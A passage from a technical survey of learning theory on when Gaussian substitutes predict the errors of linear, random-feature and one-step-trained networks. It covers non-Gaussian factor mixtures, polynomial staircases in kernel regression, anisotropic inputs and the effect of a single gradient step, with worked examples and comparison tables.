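Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, show how the central limit theorem within a class can fail. They build each input from independent factors,

x = Σₖ (ysₖ + eₖ)vₖ,

where the vₖ are fixed vectors and the eₖ are independent noise variables with variance 1 and symmetric distributions. Only a fixed number of factors are informative, meaning that sₖ > 0.

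A trained classifier gives uninformative factors small weights, so their contributions add up to approximately Gaussian noise. It gives informative factors much larger weights, and the distribution of their noise keeps its original shape in the score. Mai and Liao prove that training and test errors match those on the corresponding Gaussian mixture if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian.

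With square loss, the classifier is the same whether it is trained on the original data or on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances. Its weights depend on the training data only through the sums of xxᵀ and yx, and in the limit the effect of these sums depends only on the class means and covariances. The test error can still differ, because the distribution of scores on new data changes.

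To see this in numbers, let the vₖ be orthogonal unit vectors and let v₁ carry the whole signal, with s₁ = 2. Train least squares without a ridge on n = 10d samples. The angle θ between the weights and v₁ satisfies

cos²θ = (1 − d/n)s/(s + d/n) = 0.878.

Rescale the weights so that the component along v₁ is 1. For a new input from the positive class, the score is then

2 + e₁ + 0.373G,

where 0.373 is tan θ and G is a standard Gaussian variable that collects the noise from all the other directions.

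If e₁ is Gaussian, the total noise has standard deviation 1.067 and the error is Q(2/1.067) = 3.0%. If e₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, 2 + e₁ is either 3 or 1, and the error is the average of Q(3/0.373) and Q(1/0.373), which is 0.18%. The same classifier makes about 1/17 as many errors in the second case, although the means and covariances are the same in both.

With s₁ = 0.5, ±1 noise instead gives a higher error than Gaussian noise, 38.5% compared with 34.4%. The signal is too small to outweigh e₁ = −1, so almost half the inputs tend to fall on the wrong side.

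A random first layer does not remove this effect. A very wide random-feature model with a strong ridge behaves like the average of the labelled inputs. For s = 4 and n = 2d, its error is 3.0% with a Gaussian factor and, by the calculation above, about 0.12% with a ±1 factor.

These examples are consistent with the theorem of Dandi and colleagues because the scores within each class have two peaks, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Splitting each class by the sign of e₁ restores the equivalence. If the other factors are Gaussian, the data then form an exact mixture of four Gaussian clouds, centred at 3v₁, v₁, −v₁ and −3v₁. Whether mixture equivalence holds can depend on how finely one divides the data.

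Concentration alone does not guarantee equal test errors either. A steep S-shaped function of one Gaussian coordinate is Lipschitz and close to +1 or −1 most of the time. A GAN could therefore generate two classes whose inner-product matrix behaves like that of two Gaussian classes, but on which a classifier has a very different test error. This weakens the suggestion by Seddik and colleagues that means and covariances fully describe GAN data for a wide range of standard classifiers.

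The shape of the factors' distributions also affects which loss is best. In simulations by Mai and Liao with n = 800 and d = 200, logistic loss did no better than square loss on a Gaussian mixture with two informative factors, in line with their earlier result. When the noise in one factor was ±1, logistic loss did better, even though square loss used the best possible ridge penalty. The slope of the logistic loss is a nonlinear function of the score, so the result of training can depend on more than means and covariances.

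The mismatch shrinks when many factors share the signal. With s = 4 and known class means, classification can be perfect if a single ±1 factor carries the signal. If 16 such factors share it equally, the error is 2.5%, close to the 2.3% for Gaussian noise. This may be why Gaussian formulas work well on images whose classes differ by small amounts in hundreds of pixels.

### Comparisons on images

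The following experiments compare image data with a Gaussian substitute. In each, the evidence is plotted curves or histograms that either coincide or visibly separate.

| Work | Data | Labels | Gaussian substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seddik and colleagues | network features of 1,500 GAN images, and of 1,500 ImageNet photographs | three food classes | one Gaussian per class | eigenvalues and two leading eigenvectors match |
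| Dandi and colleagues | GAN images of clothing, after random features | odd or even class number | ten Gaussians, one per type of clothing | training and test errors match closely |
| Pesce and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, after random features | random linear function of the features | one Gaussian | training and test errors match |
| Pesce and colleagues | greyscale CIFAR10, unprocessed or after wavelet or orthogonal transforms | random linear function of the inputs | one Gaussian | training error matches, test error clearly differs |

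Seddik and colleagues extracted features from images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers with three standard image-recognition networks. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors matched those for Gaussian data even for real photographs, although their theorem covers only generated images. They did not measure classification errors.

Dandi and colleagues measured errors on images from a GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST. They passed the 784-pixel images through 1,176 random tanh features and trained both logistic and ridge regression with a weak penalty. They compared this with a mixture of ten Gaussians, even though the task had only two labels, which avoids treating several types of clothing as one Gaussian. The errors agreed, but because a generator produced the images, this is less direct evidence about photographs of real clothes.

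Pesce and colleagues used real images but replaced their labels with ones generated from a random direction. In high dimension, such a direction is almost uncorrelated with the class means, so their design meets the main condition for single-Gaussian equivalence by construction. With a vanishing ridge, the errors after a random-feature map matched those for Gaussian data with identity covariance, at two levels of label noise. With a larger ridge, a Gaussian with the features' measured covariance also predicted the errors well for ridge regression on CIFAR10 and logistic regression on MNIST. Because the labels were not the real ones, these results are not evidence that a single Gaussian would suffice for recognising digits or clothes.

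The clearest failure is in the last row of the table, where the test error on CIFAR10 without random features differed from the single-Gaussian prediction. Pesce and colleagues attribute this to the clusters' unequal covariances, which random features seem to make more alike. The training error matched the prediction, but this was guaranteed because the targets were linear and fitted by least squares.

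A close fit on data like MNIST, with the real class labels, justifies using measured means and covariances to predict how the error of a similar linear or random-feature classifier changes with the number of samples. It doesn't justify replacing the images with two spherical Gaussians, because the measured covariances can be far from spherical. It also doesn't show that the predictions will hold for methods that can use properties of the images beyond their means and covariances, such as a network that trains its first layer.

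Even for a linear classifier, a Gaussian formula that predicts test error well on one dataset may fail on another in which a few strongly non-Gaussian features determine the label. One can check for this by plotting a histogram of the classifier's scores on held-out inputs for each cluster of the Gaussian mixture that replaces the data. If a histogram has two peaks or is strongly skewed, the formula may give the wrong test error even when every mean and covariance is correct.

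## More samples, structured inputs and a trained first layer, 2022 to 2026

In the proportional limit, fixed random features learn only the linear part of a target when the inputs are isotropic, meaning equally variable in every direction. A count of sizes explains why. Suppose that the target depends on x through a single direction β of length 1. The degree-k part of feature i along β is proportional to (wᵢ·β)^k, and wᵢ·β is of order 1/√d. Over N features, these entries form a vector of length about

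√N · d^(−k/2).

The rest of the nonlinear remainder acts as noise of order 1 in every direction of feature space. If N is proportional to d, the length stays of order 1 for k = 1 and goes to zero for every higher degree, so the noise hides everything except the linear part. The higher-degree parts can rise above the noise if N is much larger, if the inputs vary strongly along β, or if training turns the first-layer weights towards β.

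### One polynomial degree at a time

By this count, the degree-k part emerges once N is of order d^k. The number of samples must also grow as d^k, because the degree-k part of a general polynomial in d variables has about d^k/k! coefficients.

In *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, Hu and Lu (2022) calculated the test error of kernel ridge regression, the infinite-width case, for n of order d^k. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and the label is a function of one linear projection of the input plus noise. When n is well above d^(k−1) but well below d^k, the error hardly changes, and the model has learned exactly the parts of the target below degree k. Around n = d^k/k!, the error moves to the next level, so the learning curve looks like a staircase.

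At each transition the error follows the formula for very wide models from the proportional limit, in new units. Let δ = k!·n/d^k, and write the kernel as f(x·x′/d), where f has Taylor coefficients f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. The coefficients above degree k add up to f₊ and act as an extra ridge penalty, which gives an effective ridge of

κ = (λ + f₊)/f_k.

The share c of the degree-k part that the model recovers solves κc = (1 − c)(δ − c). Let A_k be the variance of the target's degree-k part, A₊ the variance of all its higher-degree parts and Δ the variance of the label noise. The test error then simplifies to

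A₊ + ((1 − c)²A_k + (c²/δ)(A₊ + Δ))/(1 − c²/δ).

As in the proportional limit, the unlearned degrees remain in the error and also act as label noise.

The error can peak at each transition. If κ is zero, the noise contributes (A₊ + Δ)·min(δ, 1)/|δ − 1|, which is infinite at δ = 1. (The paper's version of this term lacks the absolute value.) Hu and Lu plot an example with the kernel function 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/30, the target t + t² + t³/2 + t⁴/20 of a projection t, noise of variance 0.25 and almost no explicit ridge. The formula gives these errors:

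| Transition | Effective ridge κ | Error before | Error at n = d^k/k! | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.53 | 11.19 | 8.7 | 4.94 |
| k = 2 | 0.067 | 4.94 | 4.7 | 1.56 |
| k = 3 | 0.003 | 1.56 | 2.8 | 0.06 |

The error has no peak at the first transition and only a slight bump at the second, but at the third it almost doubles before falling sharply. The effective ridge shrinks from one transition to the next because fewer degrees of the kernel remain to contribute to it.

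### The quadratic case at finite width

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, added a finite number of features and let n and N grow as any powers of d. They found that the error is roughly the larger of two values: the error with n samples and unlimited features, and the error with N features and unlimited samples. This rule fails when N and n are comparable, because the peak in error at N = n reappears.

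At the quadratic transition, the activation enters through its *quadratic weight*,

q = ½(E[(G² − 1)σ(G)])².

For ReLU, q is 1/(4π), or 0.080. This is most of the nonlinear weight μ⋆² = 0.091 and leaves only 0.011 for the higher degrees. Mei and Montanari's equations then hold with these replacements:

- 2N/d² for N/d, and 2n/d² for n/d
- q for μ₁², and μ⋆² − q for μ⋆²
- the quadratic part of the target for its linear part, with everything above degree two counted as noise.

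(One line of the paper has n/(2d²) where its own definition and figures have 2n/d².)

Without an explicit penalty, the effective ridge of a very wide ReLU model is 0.36 at the linear transition (n = d) but only 0.14 at the quadratic one (n = d²/2). Label noise of variance 1 therefore adds 0.44 to the error at the linear transition and 0.90 at the quadratic one. At the quadratic transition, a vanishing ridge is best only if the variance of the target's quadratic part is at least seven times the combined variance of the noise and the higher-degree parts. The corresponding ratio at the linear transition is 2.75.

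The number of random features, N, also matters on the scale of d². With unlimited data, a ReLU random-feature model leaves 31% of the variance of a quadratic target unexplained at N = d²/2, 11% at N = d² and 1.5% at N = 5d².

The peak at N = n also occurs on the flat parts of the staircase. Suppose that n and N are proportional to each other and lie well between d and d², and let A be the variance of the target above degree one. With a vanishing ridge and N > n, the error simplifies to

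A + (A + Δ)·n/(N − n).

Without label noise, a model with N = 2n thus has twice the error of a very wide one, although neither learns anything quadratic.

Hu and colleagues simulated the quadratic case with d = 100 and n = 12,500, and the errors followed the predicted curve through the peak. Their theorem treats the target's coefficients from degree k upwards as random, so it describes typical targets. They conjecture that it also holds for any fixed target.

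The theorem also requires the activation to have a nonzero part at every degree up to k, and some common activations do not. An odd activation such as erf gives an odd model, which cannot learn a quadratic target. ReLU is the sum of t/2 and |t|/2, so ReLU features without biases can only produce a linear function plus an even one. They can learn a quadratic rule, such as the one the XOR mixture requires, from about d² samples, but they cannot learn the cubic part of a target from any number of samples unless one shifts the activation.

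### Gaussian equivalence fails for other losses

Hu and colleagues showed that ridge regression still has a Gaussian substitute at these larger scales. In December 2025, Wen, Hu and colleagues found in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that the result does not extend to other losses when n and N are of order d². Their inputs come from a single isotropic Gaussian, so neither clusters nor non-Gaussian factors can cause the failure.

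The cause is the distribution of the model's scores. At this scale the model can learn a quadratic function, and in suitable coordinates such a function is a weighted sum of terms gᵢ² − 1 with independent Gaussian gᵢ. If all the weights are small, the sum is approximately Gaussian. If the target depends on a single projection u·x, however, training gives the direction u a weight that does not shrink with d. The score then behaves like

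a(G² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian noise,

with G = u·x and a constant a. The first term has a different shape from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. For instance, (G² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1 but is positive for only 31.7% of inputs, compared with 50% for a Gaussian. Squared error depends only on means, variances and covariances, so it does not register the difference, but a count of misclassified inputs does. In the proportional limit the problem does not arise for isotropic inputs because the quadratic part along u vanishes.

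Wen and colleagues conclude that the standard substitute generally fails when the label depends on one or a few linear projections of the input and the training or test loss is not quadratic.

They tested this with d = 50, n = 1,250 and ReLU features. One target was a cubic polynomial of a single projection. The other was a polynomial with random coefficients in all the coordinates and the same variance at each degree, so the Gaussian substitute predicted the same errors for both. They trained with squared or hinge loss and measured squared error or misclassification. The prediction was right in all four combinations for the random polynomial. For the single projection, it was right only when they trained with squared loss and measured squared error.

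The repair is to leave the relevant projection as it is and replace only the rest. With μ₂ = E[(G² − 1)σ(G)], feature i becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(wᵢ·u)(u·x) + ½μ₂(wᵢ·u)²((u·x)² − 1) + a Gaussian remainder,

where the remainder is independent of u·x and has the covariance that the other parts of the features would have. Wen and colleagues call this a *conditional Gaussian equivalent*. If the label depends on m projections, the model needs m(m + 1)/2 non-Gaussian terms for their squares and products. This number does not grow with d, so the error still follows from a small set of equations that a computer can solve.

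The proof replaces the training samples one at a time, as in the proportional limit, but in two passes. The first pass replaces the parts of degree three and above, and the second replaces the quadratic part. Both passes rely on a central limit theorem for Hermite polynomials of a fixed degree, under which a combination with variance 1 tends to a Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3. The single term (G² − 1)/√2 has fourth moment 15, so it is not Gaussian on its own.

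For classification, the conditional model correctly predicts how many features are needed to fit all the training labels, while the standard substitute gets this threshold wrong. When the labels are pure noise, the threshold is N = n/2, which matches Cover's classical result.

The theorem covers a narrower setting than these simulations. It assumes a smooth convex loss, a positive ridge, a polynomial activation and a linear weight that shrinks slowly as d grows. It does not cover ReLU, the hinge loss or inputs from a mixture.

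### Inputs that vary strongly in one direction

Real inputs are rarely isotropic, and a few directions often account for much of their variance. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features…*, asked whether this lets random features go beyond linear rules in the proportional limit. Their inputs are Gaussian with covariance

I + vγγᵀ,

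where γ is a direction of length 1 and v is the extra variance along it. The label is a function of ξ·x for another direction ξ of length 1, and α = γ·ξ measures how well the two directions align.

Let ηᵢ be the correlation between the input of feature i's activation and the projection that determines the label,

ηᵢ = wᵢ·(ξ + vαγ)/√(1 + vα²),

and let η be the largest absolute value among the N features. Demir and Doğan proved that if η is at most of order d^(−1/l), the activation can be replaced by

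Σⱼ (μⱼ/j!) Heⱼ(t) + independent Gaussian noise, with j from 0 to l − 1,

without changing the limiting training and test errors. Here μⱼ = E[Heⱼ(G)σ(G)], and the noise has the variance of all the omitted terms. The substitute is thus a noisy polynomial of degree l − 1.

For l = 2, it is the familiar noisy linear model, and the condition requires vα/√(1 + vα²) to stay bounded as d grows. This holds if v is fixed. It also holds if the two directions are unrelated and v grows no faster than √d, so strong variance does not help if the label is unrelated to it.

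Demir and Doğan point out that their condition is sufficient for linear behaviour but may not be necessary. The count of sizes suggests that the linear regime extends considerably further. With α = 1, ηᵢ is of order √(v/d), and the degree-k part of the features has a length of about

√N · (v/d)^(k/2).

For N proportional to d, the quadratic part reaches order 1 only when v is of order √d. The proof assumes that v grows more slowly than √d, so in the limit the noisy linear model should be accurate over the theorem's whole range. Random features begin to work on the XOR mixture at the same scale, when the squared distance of the centres from the origin reaches order √d.

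The simulations fit this reading. Demir and Doğan compared the best linear and best cubic activations with d = 400, N = 500 and α = 1. Their errors were indistinguishable when v was below about d^0.4, and the cubic activation had lower error above that. When they fixed v at √d = 20 and varied the alignment, the cubic activation's advantage emerged gradually between α = 0.3 and 0.6 and was clear above that.

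A nonlinear term helps only if the activation and the label function both contain it. The average of feature i times the label is

Σⱼ μⱼμ̃ⱼηᵢʲ/j!,

where μ̃ⱼ are the coefficients of the label function, so a zero in either list removes the term. With v = 20 and ReLU labels, the noisy linear model described tanh features accurately but not ReLU features, because tanh has no quadratic part. With tanh labels it was the other way round, because ReLU has no cubic part. This cubic effect is probably a matter of finite size. At v = √d its length shrinks like d^(−1/4), which is still 0.22 at d = 400.

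Beating a linear model also requires suitable regularisation. In the aligned case, the error of ReLU features had a double-descent peak and was higher than that of the best linear activation at intermediate sample sizes. The tuned cubic activation had no peak and always had the lowest error. When v is as large as √d, a simpler method obtains much of this gain. It uses principal component analysis to find γ from the inputs alone, then fits a polynomial in γ·x.

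Demir and Doğan also classified CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using 3,072 features and 4,000 training images. They mixed true labels with random ones to vary the correlation between inputs and labels. The polynomial substitute closely matched the random features at every level of correlation, but the gap between the random features and the noisy linear substitute widened as the correlation rose, which shows that the linear substitute fails on real images. The comparison did not include a well-tuned linear classifier on the pixels, so it does not show how much random features gain over one.

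### One gradient step makes a rank-one change

The remaining option is to train the first layer. Jimmy Ba and colleagues made this tractable in 2022 by limiting that training to a single gradient step, then fitting the output weights by ridge regression on fresh samples. After the step, the network is again a random-feature model, but its first-layer weights now depend on the labels.

The output weights aᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1/N, so the initial output is close to zero and the error on each sample is close to its label y. For squared loss, the step moves wᵢ by the step size S times the average over the samples of

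(aᵢ/√N) · y σ′(wᵢ·x) x.

The slope σ′(wᵢ·x) fluctuates around its mean, which equals μ₁. Replacing it by this mean gives

change in wᵢ ≈ (Sμ₁aᵢ/√N) · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

The vector on the right is the same for every unit and only the factor aᵢ differs, so the change to the whole weight matrix is approximately rank-one. The fluctuations of the slope add a different small vector for each unit, but these vectors have no common direction and become negligible. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs of this for step sizes from √d up to d.

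The common vector is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. On the two-class mixture, this average gives the lowest error that n labelled samples allow, so the step cannot improve on fixed features with enough width and a strong ridge. On the XOR mixture, the average has expectation zero, so the step provides no class information. One step helps only if the label has both a linear part, which reveals the direction, and a nonlinear part that remains to be learned.

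The size of the step determines which nonlinear parts become accessible. Since aᵢ is of order 1/√N, the step shifts the input of each activation by an amount of order S/d, and the degree-k part of the features along the new direction has length

√N · (S/d)^k.

With N proportional to d, this is of order 1 for the linear part when the step S is of order √d. The quadratic part requires S of order d^(3/4), and the cubic part requires S of order d^(5/6). When S is proportional to d, the shift no longer shrinks and all degrees contribute at once.

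### How the step changes the kernel

Lobo and colleagues describe the effect of the step as a change of kernel. Their inputs are isotropic, and the target is a bounded function g of one projection β·x plus noise. For a step of size d^ζ with ζ at least 1/2 and below 1, the kernel after the step is approximately

k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x′), with Γ ≈ I + Bββᵀ,

where k₀ is the kernel of the untrained features. Writing g₁ for the average slope of g, the leading part of B is μ₁²g₁²S²d/N², which grows like d^(2ζ−1). (The paper uses one symbol for both average slopes.)

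The trained network therefore acts like fixed random features on inputs stretched along the target direction. This stretching plays the same role as the extra variance v in Demir and Doğan's work, except that the network creates it from the labels. Setting B equal to √d, the scale at which quadratic terms emerged in their work, gives ζ = 3/4, which agrees with the count of sizes.

For ReLU, Lobo and colleagues also show that the step mainly raises the kernel's eigenvalue for the linear function β·x and mixes the leading eigenfunction with a quadratic function of β·x. The ReLU kernel is proportional to the length of each input, and before the step its leading eigenfunction depends only on the length of x. Stretching changes the squared length to ‖x‖² + B(β·x)², so the leading eigenfunction now also contains (β·x)².

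The kernel k₁ probably overstates what one network gains, because Lobo and colleagues average over the samples used in the step as well as over the random weights. In a single network, all units move along the same noisy average of yx. If θ is the angle between this average and β, then

cos²θ ≈ g₁²/(g₁² + E[y²]d/n).

When the linear part makes up 60% of the label variance and n = 2d, this is only 0.55. The network can then learn a nonlinear function of a direction that is well correlated with β but not equal to it. The angle between that direction and β shrinks towards zero as n/d grows.

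### One step on mixtures with structure

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, combined the gradient step with structured inputs. Their data are Gaussian mixtures. All classes have mean zero and the same total variance, and each class has a few directions of large variance. The label depends on either one projection of the input or the class.

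They condition on the class and on the input's coordinates along the class's wide directions and the gradient step. Given these few values, the rest of the input passes through the trained features as it would through ordinary random features, and a Gaussian with the same conditional mean and covariance can replace it. Wen and colleagues use the same idea at quadratic scaling.

A polynomial can then replace the activation. Let the *data spread* be the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance, and suppose that the step size times the spread grows like d^b. If b lies between (l − 2)/(l − 1) and (l − 1)/l, a noisy polynomial of degree l − 1 has the same limiting errors as the network:

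| Exponent b | Degree of the substitute |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 2 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 3 |

These degrees are upper limits, and how much of them the network can use depends on the source of the growth. If the growth comes only from the spread and the label depends on the wide direction, counting sizes gives the same boundaries as the table, with quadratic terms appearing from b = 1/2 and cubic terms from b = 2/3. If it comes only from the step size, quadratic terms appear from b = 3/4 and cubic terms from b = 5/6.

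This probably explains why, in simulations with d = n = 1,000 and b just below 3/4, the error rose when more of the product came from the step size and less from the spread. Demir and Doğan conclude that structure in the data helps more than a large learning rate. In all their simulations, the network and its polynomial substitute had nearly the same test error.

Demir and Doğan also tested the substitute on images from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The tasks were to tell T-shirts from trousers and sandals from ankle boots. A polynomial of degree four had nearly the same error as the network, even though b was 1, which the polynomial theorem excludes. To satisfy their assumptions, they had first removed the mean of each class, rescaled the images and added noise. Without class means, the expected average of yx is zero, so the gradient step has no class direction to learn.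 The experiment therefore supports the polynomial substitute but gives little evidence about the benefit of training the first layer on clothing images.

### What each option costs

The table compares what a model needs to learn the degree-k part of a target, for k ≥ 2. The exponents in the last two rows come from the count of sizes and ignore constant factors.

| Setting | Samples and features | Further requirement | What the model can learn |
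|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, isotropic inputs | both of order d^k | an activation with a degree-k part | any polynomial of degree k |
| Fixed features, one direction of large variance | both of order d | variance of order d^(1−1/k) in a direction that determines the label | functions of degree k in that direction |
| One gradient step, isotropic inputs | both of order d | a step of order d^(1−1/(2k)) and a target with a linear part | functions of degree k in the estimated target direction |

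For a quadratic target with d = 1,000, fixed features on isotropic inputs need about half a million samples and at least as many features, but they can then learn a quadratic function of all the coordinates together. The theory is also most complete for this case. It gives exact errors for ridge regression at any width, although only for inputs on a sphere.

Large variance in the relevant direction reduces the number of samples needed to a few thousand, but the user cannot choose the data's variance. A gradient step gives a similar advantage on isotropic inputs, but it requires a second set of samples and works only if the average of yx points towards the relevant direction. For XOR-type labels this average vanishes, and the network needs many steps, as in Glasgow's analysis.
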